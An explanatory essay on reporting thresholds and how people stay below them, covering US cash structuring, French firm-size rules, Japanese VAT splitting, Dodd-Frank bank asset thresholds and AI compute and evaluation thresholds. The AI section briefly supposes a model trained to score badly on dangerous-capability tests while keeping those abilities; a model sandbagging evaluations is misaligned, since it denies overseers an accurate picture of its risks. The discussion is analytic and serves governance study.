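# Structuring Around Reporting Thresholds and the Rules Against It

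## What a reporting threshold is and why anyone stays below it

In the United States, a shopkeeper who takes $12,000 in cash to her bank triggers a report to the government, but one who takes $9,000 doesn't, because the reporting threshold is $10,000. A reporting threshold is a number above which a legal duty begins. Lawmakers also attach duties to other numbers, such as a firm's headcount, the value of a bank's assets, an online platform's user count and, in recent years, the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Some people and firms arrange their affairs to stay below these numbers and avoid the duties.

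The shopkeeper's bank files a Currency Transaction Report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The bank asks for her driver's license and Social Security number, but she files nothing herself. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers* explains that there is no general ban on handling large amounts of cash, and that the bank must file whatever the reason for the transaction. So she has broken no law and owes no money. She might still wonder whether to bring in $6,000 today and $6,000 tomorrow.

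### The four parts of a threshold

The $10,000 figure is only one part of the rule, which also specifies what is measured, whose total counts, what period the total covers, and what duty follows.

In the shopkeeper's case, the measure is currency, meaning notes and coin, so $12,000 of card sales would not count. The total is for one person and includes cash that others deposit on her behalf, so sending her brother with half the money doesn't reduce it. The period is a single day, and the bank must add up that day's transactions. The duty is to file a report, and it applies only above $10,000, so a deposit of exactly $10,000 doesn't trigger it.

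Each part matters as much as the number. Suppose the shop takes in $2,000 of cash a day, six days a week. If the owner deposits the cash every evening, her bank never files a report. If she deposits the week's $12,000 every Saturday, the bank files one every week. The results differ only because the threshold applies to each day's total.

Thresholds outside banking can have the same four parts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper mostly about AI, gives the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms with 45 million or more users in the Union. The measure is active users, the total is for one service, the period is a monthly average, and the duty is to assess the risks the service poses to society.

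### The cliff edge

A tax example shows why someone would give something up to stay under a threshold. Shaviro (2010), writing on a tax policy blog, imagines a 10% income tax that applies only to people who earn $100,000 or more, but applies to all of their income. Someone on $99,999.99 who earns one more cent then owes $10,000. She would have to earn about $111,111 to get back to her earlier after-tax income, so nobody who could choose would pick an income between $100,000 and that amount.

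Economists use the term "notch" for a threshold at which the whole cost of the reporting duties applies at once. A plainer name is "cliff edge".

A reporting duty can work the same way, with compliance costs in place of the tax. Suppose a rule that applies from 50 employees costs a firm $40,000 a year in paperwork, audits and advice. The firm has 49 employees, and each extra one would add $5,000 a year to its profit before that cost. Hiring one more would leave it $35,000 a year worse off, and it would have to hire eight, reaching 57, to break even. In general, if the duty costs F a year and a firm just below the threshold would earn g a year from each of the n steps it wants to take, staying below is more profitable whenever F is greater than g × n.

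A firm with enough orders to employ 52 people will therefore stop at 49 if its owner does the calculation, while a firm with enough orders to employ 80 will cross the threshold and still come out $115,000 ahead. There should be a cluster of firms at 49, fewer firms from 50 to 56, and little change at larger sizes. Economists call the cluster "bunching".

For the shopkeeper, the burden of crossing the threshold, F, seems tiny, since she only shows a license and the bank does the rest. But staying below it takes only a second trip to the bank, so a mild dislike of government files could be enough to make her split the deposit. FinCEN's examples of illegal splitting include people with legitimate money, such as a man who sold his truck for $15,000 and someone who needs $18,000 for wood-carving supplies. A firm that stays at 49 employees loses business, which limits how many firms do it, but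 people splitting cash have no similar deterrent.

### Four ways to be below the line

A bank can't tell much from the amount of a $9,000 deposit. Customers could have quite different reasons for depositing that amount, and the law treats those reasons differently.

Most people below a reporting threshold are there only because their transactions are small. A shop owner who deposits $2,000 every evening because she doesn't like leaving cash in the till may never have heard of the $10,000 threshold, and she has no duty under it.

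Other people stay below a threshold by choosing not to grow. The owner of the 49-person firm turns down a contract because it would mean hiring a fiftieth worker. This is lawful, since a firm has no general obligation to expand, but the work may go undone or go to a worse firm. The regulator is not misled about the firm's size, because it does have only 49 workers.

Splitting means dividing one activity, firm or model into parts that each fall below the threshold. For example, the owner of an 80-person firm might turn it into two companies of 40. The business is as big as before, though every number she reports is true. Whether she has done anything wrong depends on how the law treats the two companies. If it counts them separately and has no rule against splitting, she has practised avoidance, which keeps within the letter of the law. She commits evasion, which breaks the law, if it requires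 the companies to be counted together and she ignores the duty to report. US cash-reporting law goes further and makes it a crime to break up a transaction to escape the report, even when no single day's total passes $10,000.

A firm can also lie about the number, for example by reporting 49 employees when it has 60. Where the law requires the report, this is evasion and always unlawful. It's a little less clear when a company has set the threshold for itself in a voluntary policy, because a false figure might then break no reporting law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article on AI rules, raises the possibility that false-advertising and consumer-protection law could apply to companies that make misleading public claims about their AI systems.

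Real cases are not always so easy to classify. Suppose the shopkeeper has always banked on Saturdays and now switches to every evening. She has done nothing wrong if her reason is a burglary down the street, but she is splitting if she wants the bank to stop filing reports, even though the deposits look identical in both cases. Similarly, a firm with 49 employees that gives its extra work to contractors could be choosing not to grow or could be splitting, and the answer probably depends on whether the rule counts contractors.

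### Why lawmakers use bright lines anyway

Instead of setting a number, lawmakers could tell banks to report "unusually large" deposits and leave banks and courts to decide what that covers. Legal scholars call such an instruction a standard, and a fixed line like $10,000 a rule. According to Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to settle the content in advance. Standards take more work afterwards, both for people trying to learn what they may do and for judges deciding whether they complied. Bank tellers handle cash deposits all day, so it makes sense to settle once which ones they must report.

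Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to what they are about to do. To apply a reporting threshold, a teller only has to add up the day's cash, and a shopkeeper can do the same sum before leaving the shop.

Thresholds also spare small actors from having to show that they are harmless. Heim and Koessler describe a good threshold as an initial filter that picks out, with little effort, the few cases that deserve a closer look and lets the rest go. They give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration passes a set level and does a thorough risk assessment only if it does.

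Lawmakers give up accuracy when they set a fixed threshold. In Kaplow's terms, rules are over- and underinclusive. The $10,000 threshold applies to the man who sold his truck but not to a drug dealer with $9,500.

Thresholds also become outdated. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The study also found that the number of reports had risen by about 62% since fiscal year 2002. Inflation may account for part of the rise. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise the threshold, as Roland reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). By September, the Treasury was considering an increase and whether to account for how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's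 *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The second change would make the rule more accurate but a bit harder to apply.

A subtler loss arises because everyone knows where the line is. Categories simplify the world by dividing it into chunks, as Fennell argues in *Sizing Up Categories*, but strategic behaviour can scramble the signal they give. Once enough people split their deposits, a deposit below $10,000 no longer reliably indicates a small transaction. One response is to make the categories finer, so that less depends on any one line. Fennell also takes seriously the opposite approach of making them larger. The *Introduction* to the issue of *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* (2021) that carried the article explains that larger categories can, in some circumstances, leave people with less reason to manipulate which side they fall on.

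A clear line doesn't have to create a cliff edge. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) distinguishes whether a law is a precise rule or a vague standard from whether it is "smooth" or "bumpy". In a smooth law, a gradual change in what someone does produces a gradual change in what happens to them. Shaviro's imaginary tax could be made smooth while keeping its line at exactly $100,000. If it applied only to income above that line, the first extra cent would cost a tenth of a cent in tax.

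Reports are harder to phase in gradually than taxes, since a bank either files one or doesn't, but regulators can still choose how much a report requires. Heim and Koessler recommend attaching lighter requirements to cruder measures. The easiest measures to take often track risk loosely, so they would tie the more demanding requirements to measures that identify risky models more reliably. This should also reduce avoidance, because a lighter duty means a smaller F, so fewer people would find it worth the trouble to stay below the threshold.

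### The AI versions

AI developers face two main kinds of thresholds. Some laws impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Some companies' safety policies call for safeguards once a model does well enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A developer would need roughly 53,000 of those chips running for that week to reach 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

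A threshold based on training compute is convenient in many of the same ways as the $10,000 threshold. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and the cloud companies that rent out the chips can check it without seeing the model. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold leaves students and small firms alone. But compute is a crude measure of danger. More compute tends to mean fewer prediction errors, which tend to mean more abilities, which tend to mean more risk, but each of those links is loose.

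Heim and Koessler claim that a big advantage of compute thresholds is that they are hard to cheat. With a given method of training, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. If so, staying below the threshold would be a choice not to grow, and the regulator would have little to worry about.

Tests, or evaluations, measure something closer to what people fear. Some are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that yield a score. In others, called red-teaming, people probe the model for weaknesses and harmful behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all adopted policies that tie protective measures to a model's level of ability. But nobody can run a test until the model exists, and two competent evaluators may reach different results. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities while leaving those abilities largely intact. This is very close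 to lying about the number, but much harder to prove than a false headcount.

Three ordinary techniques complicate both kinds of threshold:

- Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data.
- Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, the teacher.
- Scaffolding is the software around a model, such as tools, memory and control loops, that lets it do more than it can alone.

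Developers use all of these every day to make better or cheaper products, often with no thought of any threshold. But these methods can make a model more capable without raising the measured number by much. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute of the main training run, Heim and Koessler report, while the improvements developers make after that run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model that finished its main run just below a threshold could, with enough of this work, perform like one well above it. That is a problem for Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is hard to cheat, which assumes a fixed training method. They would leave the compute count alone and test the improved model instead. Evaluation scores have a similar weakness, because developers have no common standard for when in a model's life to test it, and a score from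 before users connect the model to new tools may be a poor measure of what it can do afterwards.

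## How staying below shows up in data: firms at employee and tax thresholds

Nobody can tell from a single firm with 49 employees whether its owner is deliberately staying below a 50-employee threshold or just has enough work for 49 people. It is easier to tell across thousands of firms, because there is no ordinary reason for far more of them to have 49 employees than 48 or 50. Economists measure this clustering, called bunching, by estimating how many firms of each size there would be without the rule and comparing that with the actual number.

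### Counting the extra firms and the missing ones

Suppose a country would have 100 firms at every size from 49 to 57 employees if no rule took effect at 50. Instead, it has 180 firms at 49 and 90 at each size from 50 to 57. That is 80 extra firms at 49 and 80 missing from 50 to 57, ten at each of the eight sizes. Since the numbers match, the simplest explanation is that 80 firms that would have grown a little larger stopped at 49.

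Some firms still exceed the threshold, with 90 at each size above it. Some of their owners may find the duties cheap to meet, some may not know about them, and others may have 52 employees only briefly while growing to 80.

The main criticism of this method is that nobody observes the country without the rule, so the 100 is an assumption. In real economies, larger firms are rarer than smaller ones. If the expected number fell by about 3.5% with each extra employee, which is roughly the rate among French manufacturers near this size, the country should have about 685 firms with 50 to 57 employees, not 800. It has 720, so the same data now show a small surplus above the line instead of a gap. The spike at 49 remains because it is too sharp for any smooth curve to explain. Bunching estimates are therefore more trustworthy when they rely on a sharp spike than on a shallow gap spread over many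 sizes.

Researchers can choose the expected distribution in a few ways. They can fit a curve to firms well away from the threshold and extend it across the range near the threshold, but they must decide how far away is far enough. They can use a mathematical law that firm sizes seem to follow elsewhere. Or they can use the actual distribution from before the rule existed, which is probably the best option when the data go back that far.

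### France's 50-employee threshold

France is the most studied case. A firm that reaches 50 employees has had to set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) tried to estimate the cost of those duties using only the number of firms of each size.

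The data are the headcounts that firms reported in their tax returns, with about 200,000 manufacturers in the main sample. Firm sizes in many countries follow a power law, so a chart of the number of firms against their size is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. In France, the line has a bulge from about 46 to 49 employees, then a valley up to about 58, after which it continues at the same slope but lower down.

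The lower line is what drives their result. A one-off cost of crossing would produce a bulge and a valley, but large firms would return to the original line, as the 80-person firm in the earlier example did. A cost that grows with every worker makes all the larger firms smaller than they would have been. In the model, the number of firms beyond the valley shrinks by this factor:

τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

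Here τ is 1 plus the extra cost per worker as a share of the wage, and β is the slope of the line, about 1.8. The term θ describes how output grows with staff, so that doubling the workforce would double output at θ = 1 and less than double it at lower values. Garicano and colleagues took θ = 0.8 from earlier research and estimated an extra cost of 2.3% of wages. These values give 1.023^(−4), or about 0.91, so there are roughly 9% fewer firms at each larger size than the pattern among small firms predicts.

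The initial cost of crossing the threshold is low, at about a fifth of one average annual wage (roughly €6,700) for the fiftieth worker. It then rises by 2.3% of a wage with each further worker.

They estimate that the rules about staff committees cost the French economy 3.4% of GDP in total. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3%, nearly all of it the money and time that firms spend on complying, which the calculation treats as pure waste. Only 0.02% of GDP is lost because workers end up in the wrong firms. The rest of the 3.4% arises because French wages can't fall far enough to offset the cost, which leads to about 140,000 lost jobs.

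Compliance may not be all waste if works councils do some good. Garicano and colleagues argue that if workers valued the duties, firms above 50 employees should be able to pay slightly lower wages, but wages don't drop at that threshold. They concede that this test would miss benefits to anyone outside the firm.

The estimates also depend on the model's assumptions. With θ = 0.5, the same data imply an extra cost of 5.9% of wages, though the 3.4% figure barely changes. An earlier version of the paper estimated the loss at below 1% of GDP with flexible wages and above 5% with rigid wages.

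### How much of the spike is real?

All of this assumes that a firm that declares 49 employees has 49 employees. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) tested that assumption in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, using the records that French employers must send to the social security system for every worker. These records include start and end dates and hours, and errors in them can lead to heavy fines. When the researchers used them to recalculate each firm's headcount, following exactly the definition in the tax form, the spike at 49 disappeared.

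Many firms report the wrong headcount even when they have nothing to gain. Only 10% to 20% of firms declared exactly the number that the payroll records imply, and at sizes well below 50 employees, about half declared too few. That share rose to about 70% at 50 employees, where a low figure becomes useful.

Firms that underreported also tended to leave out just enough employees to declare 49. Leaving out exactly one employee became much more common at a true size of 50, leaving out exactly two became more common at 51, and so on. Some firms were still doing this more than 20 employees above the threshold.

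Firms with a payroll count of 48 do not often appear to have declared one employee too many on their tax returns. They should if the returns were accurate and the payroll count was just noisy, because noise would spread a real spike at 49 to the sizes on both sides. This seems to me the most convincing part of the case that firms under-report, because it's hard to think of an innocent mistake that goes only in the direction that avoids a works council.

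A wrong number on a tax form can help a firm avoid setting up a works council, even though that duty depends on a different count, in full-time equivalents. Outsiders can't easily work out that count. Unions and employees can look up only the declared figure, and Askenazy and colleagues found no sign that labour inspectors checked firm size. The share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared size reaches 50, but hardly changes when the actual full-time equivalent size does. Profit sharing follows the same pattern.

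One court case shows how hard it can be to establish a firm's true headcount. Workers claimed profit sharing for 2005, and the firm replied that it had been too small to owe it. The works council's auditor put its headcount in November 2004 at 50.31, and the employer's auditor put it at 49.98. In 2017, France's highest civil court ruled in favour of the higher count.

Garicano and colleagues thought misreported headcounts were unlikely to matter, because employers who lie to the authorities risk large fines and prison. Those penalties apply to lies that reduce a tax bill, but the headcount on the form generally doesn't affect the tax. They also noted that investment per worker rises just below the threshold, as it would if firms were buying machines to avoid hiring, but misreporting could produce the same rise. A firm with 53 workers that invests €530,000 spends €10,000 per worker, but it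 appears to spend about €10,800 if it declares 49.

Their better defence is that the estimate comes mainly from the lower line beyond the valley, not from the spike, and that payroll data give similar results. This part of the dispute remains open and depends on the assumed distribution. If a straight line doesn't quite fit, the misfit would look like a cost.

Askenazy and colleagues find that profits are about €1,100 per employee lower in firms that declare 50 or more employees, or €55,000 for a firm of 50. But works councils and profit sharing account for around €40,000 of this, and much of that money goes to the workers. Firms that declare 49 employees don't grow more slowly afterwards, and value added per worker is about the same on both sides of the threshold. The researchers conclude that the duties do cost something, since firms wouldn't otherwise avoid them, but probably less than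 3.4% of GDP.

### The 2019 reform

The PACTE law of May 2019 kept the 50-employee threshold but changed how long a firm must be at or above it before it counts as crossed. Previously, a firm owed profit sharing if it had 50 employees for six months of the financial year. Since January 2020, a firm crosses a threshold only after five consecutive years at or above it, and one full calendar year below it restarts the count. The law also moved many duties to three common levels, 11, 50 and 250 employees, after officials had counted 199 headcount thresholds, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale. The older counting rule still applies to works councils.

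The reform helps a firm that takes on extra people for one busy year. It also gives owners a new way to avoid the threshold rules. A firm could employ 60 people for four years, drop to 49 in the fifth, and restart the count.

The main evaluation so far is Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif*, a study for France Stratégie, the government's policy-analysis body. In the 2018 tax returns, 1,213 firms declared 49 employees and 537 declared 50. The spike just below 50 has been shrinking. In 2016, 39 firms declared 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that declared 48 or 49, and in 2022 the figure was 52.

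The improvement began in 2018, before the new rule applied, so the law may not be the cause. That year, the social security agencies also started sending firms an official headcount, which may have made it awkward to declare a different one. Mikayelyan and colleagues mention both explanations but don't test either. Whatever the cause, a shrinking spike in the tax returns mostly means that firms are declaring more accurately.

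The payroll data show no spike before or after the reform. There are slightly more firms with 30 to 50 employees than a power law would predict, and those firms grow a little more slowly, so some owners may start limiting growth long before they reach 49 employees. Mikayelyan and colleagues call the effect modest and found no change in it after 2020. They also acknowledge doubts about whether the power law should apply to firms at all. A firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 could not complete its five years until the end of 2024, so data up to 2022 can't show what owners do when the period ends.

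### Firms that divide

An owner who wants to keep growing can split the business instead. Japan gave owners a strong reason to do this in April 1989, when it introduced a 3% value-added tax. Onji (2009) found in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* that companies clustered just below one of the tax's thresholds afterwards.

Normally a firm pays the tax on its sales minus the tax on its purchases. Firms with sales of up to ¥500 million (about $3.3 million) could use a simpler method, which assumed that purchases were 80% of sales. They paid 3% of the remaining 20%, or 0.6% of sales. A firm whose purchases were really 65% of sales would have owed 1.05% under the normal method, so it kept the difference. At ¥500 million of sales, the firm saved about ¥2.25 million a year, and it lost the whole saving if its sales went over that limit. A company with ¥1 billion of sales could split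 into two equal firms and get the saving twice.

Onji had data from before the tax, so he didn't need to assume a curve. In a 2006 draft of the paper, he compared the sales of companies in large corporate groups in 1988 and 1990, adjusting for changes in their industry, age, region and so on. Companies became about 12% more common at the ¥500 million line, and nearly all of that increase remained after the adjustment. They became rarer between ¥560 million and ¥1,080 million. That range suggests companies were splitting, since those merely turning down sales would mostly come from just above the line, while a company with sales of up to ¥1 billion can get under ¥500 million by splitting in half. The same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when there was no threshold at ¥500 million, showed no such changes.

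He then looked at 7,619 new subsidiaries and estimated that the tax explained 10.7% to 12.7% of those that groups founded between July 1988 and March 1991. One trucking group set up a subsidiary in November 1988, while the tax bill was going through parliament. The new company shared an address, telephone number and company representative with an existing subsidiary, and the two had combined sales of ¥529 million.

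The timing supports Onji's case, but imperfectly. Japan was in a boom, when firms were founding companies for many reasons, and some groups may have reorganised before the 1988 figures, since the plan was public by June of that year. His sample also covers only groups with a listed parent. The tax lost through splitting was small, about ¥22 billion in 1990, or 3.4% of what the special treatment of small businesses cost. Most of the benefit of that treatment went to firms that were small anyway. Japan had rules for taxing some related companies together, but they were easy to get around.

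In France, by contrast, Mikayelyan and colleagues looked for firms that create subsidiaries to stay under the headcount thresholds and found no sign of them. Garicano and colleagues had earlier found the break at 50 employees among independent firms as well as members of groups, so splitting can't explain all of it. The break was weaker, though, when they added each group's companies together. A likely reason for the difference is that a French owner could avoid a works council by reporting 49 employees on a form, which is much cheaper than running two companies.

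### Telling the three apart

Turning down work to stay below a threshold is a real response, because the business ends up smaller than it would have been. Splitting or misreporting leaves the business the same size, but can look identical in a regulator's files. The table shows what different records would contain for an owner with enough work for 60 people.

| What the owner does | Declared headcount | Payroll headcount | Payroll headcount of all her firms |
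|---|---|---|---|
| Turns down work | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Divides the business | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 | 60 |
| Misreports | 49 | 60 | 60 |
| Hires contractors for the rest | 49 | 49 | 49 |

Payroll records expose misreporting only because employers compile them for another purpose and have little reason to distort them. A second source from the same form would be useless. Ownership records expose splitting but don't show why an owner has two companies. The timing helps answer that, as it did in Japan. To establish a real response, a researcher has to rule out misreporting and splitting, then find that something besides headcount is lower, such as output or growth.

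Firms that use contractors, in the last row, are the hardest to detect. Earlier research that Mikayelyan and colleagues cite found that French industrial firms used subcontractors between 1984 and 2003 to stay below the thresholds while their business kept growing. Such a firm has an accurate tax return and payroll and no subsidiaries, so a researcher would notice the avoidance only by looking at what the firm buys from other firms.

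## Banks below the Dodd-Frank asset thresholds

A French firm could get below 50 employees by underreporting its headcount, but US banks would find it harder to misreport their size because they file detailed balance sheets with their regulators every quarter. A bank that reports $9.8 billion in assets may have sold some bonds just before the reporting date, but it probably did have about $9.8 billion on that date. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021) point out in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* that a parent company has to count the assets of all its banks together, so splitting a $14 billion bank into two $7 billion banks would not lower its total. Bunching among banks is therefore more likely than bunching among French firms to mean that they are actually limiting their size.

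### What changed at $10 billion and $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the 2008 financial crisis, imposed new requirements on banks that crossed $10 billion in assets. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces rules on matters such as honest loan terms, began supervising these banks. The banks also had to run an annual stress test, forecasting their losses and capital in a bad economy, and publish the results.

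The most visible cost for banks with more than $10 billion in assets was a cap on the fee they charge a shop when a customer pays by debit card. The cap is 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, or 23 cents on a $40 purchase, and it roughly halved the average fee. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimated that these banks together lost about $10 billion a year, even after allowing for other fees they might raise.

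Banks with at least $50 billion in assets faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements and further stress tests, and had to submit an annual "living will", a plan for winding the bank up if it fails.

These duties depend on different measures of a bank's assets. The debit cap depends on assets on 31 December, the stress test used a four-quarter average, and the consumer bureau generally takes over only after four straight quarters above $10 billion. If a bank has $10.4 billion all year and drops to $9.9 billion by selling bonds just before New Year's Eve, it escapes the debit cap and the bureau. Its four-quarter average is still about $10.3 billion, so it would have had to run the stress test.

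In 2018, Congress raised Dodd-Frank's main asset threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion and exempted most banks below the new threshold from the stress tests. It left the Federal Reserve some discretion over banks with more than $100 billion, which the Fed sorted into tiers in 2019. The cap on debit card interchange fees and supervision by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau still start at $10 billion.

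### Waiting, then buying

In *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Morgan and Yang looked at banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets in roughly the five years before and after the Act, counting each bank once a quarter. Before the Act, 48% of these observations were below $10 billion, about what one would expect if the threshold had no effect. Afterwards, 77% were. They found no such shift among banks with $7 billion to $9 billion or $11 billion to $13 billion in assets.

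They also found that banks with between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets went on to spend the next four quarters above $10 billion in 25 of 167 cases before the Act (15%) and 16 of 217 afterwards (7%). Both changes are statistically significant by the usual tests, but those tests may overstate the strength of the evidence. A bank that stayed at $9.6 billion for five years would appear 20 times, so the 217 cases could come from a few dozen banks.

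Ballew and colleagues counted 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion in assets at some point before 2015, and only three were still below the $10 billion threshold at the end of 2016. Banks grew more slowly as they approached the threshold, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits. They grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks.

Because the full cost of the duties begins once a bank crosses the threshold, a merger is a good way to cross it. Suppose the duties cost a bank $6 million a year and it earns 1.6% on its assets. If it has $9.9 billion in assets and grows by $300 million, it earns an extra $4.8 million a year but ends up $1.2 million a year worse off. If it buys a $3 billion bank instead, it earns an extra $48 million a year. It has to pay for the purchase, but the $6 million is now a small part of the decision. So the bank has a reason to wait at $9.9 billion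 until a large enough bank comes up for sale.

Banks that delayed acquisitions earned a lower return on their assets while they waited, and the banks they eventually bought were larger and riskier. These results aren't very solid, though, because when Ballew and colleagues controlled for each bank's fixed characteristics, their main estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant.

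Researchers disagree about whether borrowers were affected. According to Ballew and colleagues, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks with between $7 billion and $10 billion in assets slowed their lending compared with smaller banks, and that banks just below the threshold charged more for syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Ballew and colleagues themselves found no change in small-business lending or in loan rates, and concluded that banks had cut back on securities instead. The two studies looked at different kinds of loans, so both could be right.

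### The $250 million threshold

The years before Dodd-Frank are an awkward baseline because they include the financial crisis. A much lower threshold allows a cleaner comparison. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 pushes banks to lend in the poorer parts of the areas they serve, and in 1995 regulators created a lighter version of its rules for banks with less than $250 million in assets. These banks had simpler examinations, every five years instead of every two, and didn't have to publish where their small-business loans went.

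A bank counted as small if its assets were below $250 million on 31 December of either of the previous two years. A bank that reported $249 million and $265 million in alternate years would therefore never count as large.

In *Strategically Staying Small*, Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022) compared the sizes of banks in 1996–2004 with their sizes in 1986–1994, adjusting for the number of banks in each period. They found 598 more bank-years just below the threshold than the earlier period predicts, or about 66 banks in a typical year. When they instead fitted a curve to the later period alone, they found 410. Both methods show bunching, but the second estimate is nearly a third smaller because it uses a different expected distribution. They found no bunching at $150 million or $350 million, where no rule applied.

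They also followed the banks that had between $200 million and $250 million in assets in 1994. After the reform, these banks' growth fell by 4.4 percentage points a year relative to other banks below $350 million, and by 2.4 points relative to banks of all sizes. These are large drops, since the average bank grew by 5.6% a year after inflation. The two groups had grown at similar rates until the gap opened in 1995.

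Some of the lost growth was in lending. Banks near the threshold became 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more likely to reject home-loan applications that would have counted under the Act, compared with other applications, and other banks didn't make up for the lost loans. Most research finds that the Act increased lending in poorer areas overall, but the threshold seems to have reversed a little of that increase among the people the Act was supposed to help.

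Regulators changed the rules again in 2005, so that the full set of tests applied only above $1 billion. The bunching at $250 million disappeared, and no new cluster formed at $1 billion. Cespedes and colleagues suggest that banks near $1 billion had already built the systems they needed for the full tests, so they had little to gain from staying smaller. The cost of crossing the threshold would then be mostly a one-time expense. They can't rule out a continuing cost, and the extra profit that banks near $250 million made on their loans is some evidence of one.

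### Estimating the cost from the bunching

Banks complain about the cost of compliance but have an interest in exaggerating it. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) therefore estimated it from how far banks were willing to shrink to stay below the thresholds, in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*.

Their model assumes that a bank must offer depositors a higher rate to attract more money. The last bit of growth therefore earns very little, and a bank slightly below its best size loses almost nothing. If a bank's best size is S and it shrinks to the threshold T, the share of its profit that it keeps is:

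(1 + x)e^(−x), where x = ln(S/T)

Now suppose the duties take a share τ of the profit of every bank above the threshold. Between the banks that shrink to avoid this and the larger ones that pay is a marginal bank that does equally well either way, so:

τ = 1 − (1 + x)e^(−x)

The only unknown is the marginal bank's best size. To estimate it, Alvero and colleagues assumed that bank sizes would follow a power law without the rule, as Garicano and colleagues did for French firms, and that reported assets vary a little around the size a bank aims for. They then chose the values that best fit the actual sizes. According to their 2021 conference slides, the marginal bank at the $10 billion threshold had a best size of $10.97 billion, which makes x about 0.093 and τ about 0.4%. A bank of that size would earn about $176 million a year, so it would give up roughly $710,000 a year to stay at $10 billion.

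The 2022 working-paper version puts the cost at 0.41% of profits at the $10 billion threshold and a further 0.11% at $50 billion. The paper's headline figure of $4.16 million a year is for a bank with $50 billion in assets and covers both thresholds. Industry surveys and similar estimates range from 0.9% to 9.9% of profits, and the highest comes from a survey of ten banks.

The method passes some sensible checks, finding no cost at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began, or at $10 billion and $50 billion before the Act. After the 2018 law, the estimate at $10 billion fell by about half and the one at $50 billion fell almost to zero, though only one year of data was available. The $50 billion estimate was never very precise. Its standard error is 0.046, and the data are consistent with anything from about 0.02% to 0.2%. Morgan and Yang had found no systematic evidence of avoidance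 there, because only a handful of banks were near that size.

However, 0.41% is hard to reconcile with the cost of the debit cap. If the cap alone cost banks $10 billion a year, and that were 0.41% of their profits, they would be earning about $2.4 trillion a year, far more than US banks make.

The most likely explanation is that banks near the threshold were still growing. In the model, each bank chooses a size and stays there. But a bank that expects to have $15 billion in a few years won't stay at $10 billion indefinitely to avoid the duties, so it adds little to the bunching. Alvero and colleagues found that leaving out the first few years after the Act barely changed their estimate, and that only about two banks a year between $10 billion and $13 billion were involved in a merger. These findings ease the concern that banks were slow to adjust, but they don't show that banks intended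 to stay near the threshold. The estimate may be closer to what banks would pay to postpone the duties than to the full cost of the duties.

### A distortion or a brake?

ICLE, a law and economics think tank, argues in a 2026 white paper that badly chosen thresholds create "compliance cliffs" unrelated to risk, and that banks respond by slowing their growth, rearranging their balance sheets or merging to spread the fixed costs.

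If the duties are a burden, banks might charge borrowers more. Dhasmana (2026) tested this in *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit*, using small-business loans that the US government partly guarantees. She compared interest rates at banks just above and just below $10 billion in assets, in 2006–2009 and from 2012 onwards. Rates at the banks above the threshold rose by 0.5 to 0.86 percentage points relative to those below, which is about $450 to $770 in extra interest in the first year of a $90,000 loan.

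This evidence is weaker than it looks. Dhasmana ran the same calculation at made-up thresholds of $6 billion, $7 billion and $8 billion, and got increases of 1, 0.77 and 0.78 points. None of these is statistically significant, but they are about as big as the increase at the real threshold. The $6 billion result can't be a side effect of the $10 billion rule, because every bank in that comparison had less than $10 billion. Dhasmana also attributes the increase to banks that do a lot of business lending, but in the paper's own table the increase is 0.2 points at those banks and 0.86 points at banks that do less of it. Changes in the size and length of the loans were not significant.

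Jeremy Stein, then a Federal Reserve governor, took a more favourable view. Very large banks can endanger the whole financial system when they fail, so regulators might want banks to be smaller. They could cap bank size or make size expensive, with capital requirements that rise as a bank grows. Stein compared the second approach to a progressive tax. Its advantage is that a bank with a very good reason to grow can still do so if it is willing to pay. Morgan and Yang apply the same reasoning to other size-based rules, and suggest that the bunching at $10 billion is a sign that higher thresholds could restrain the banks whose failure could endanger the system.

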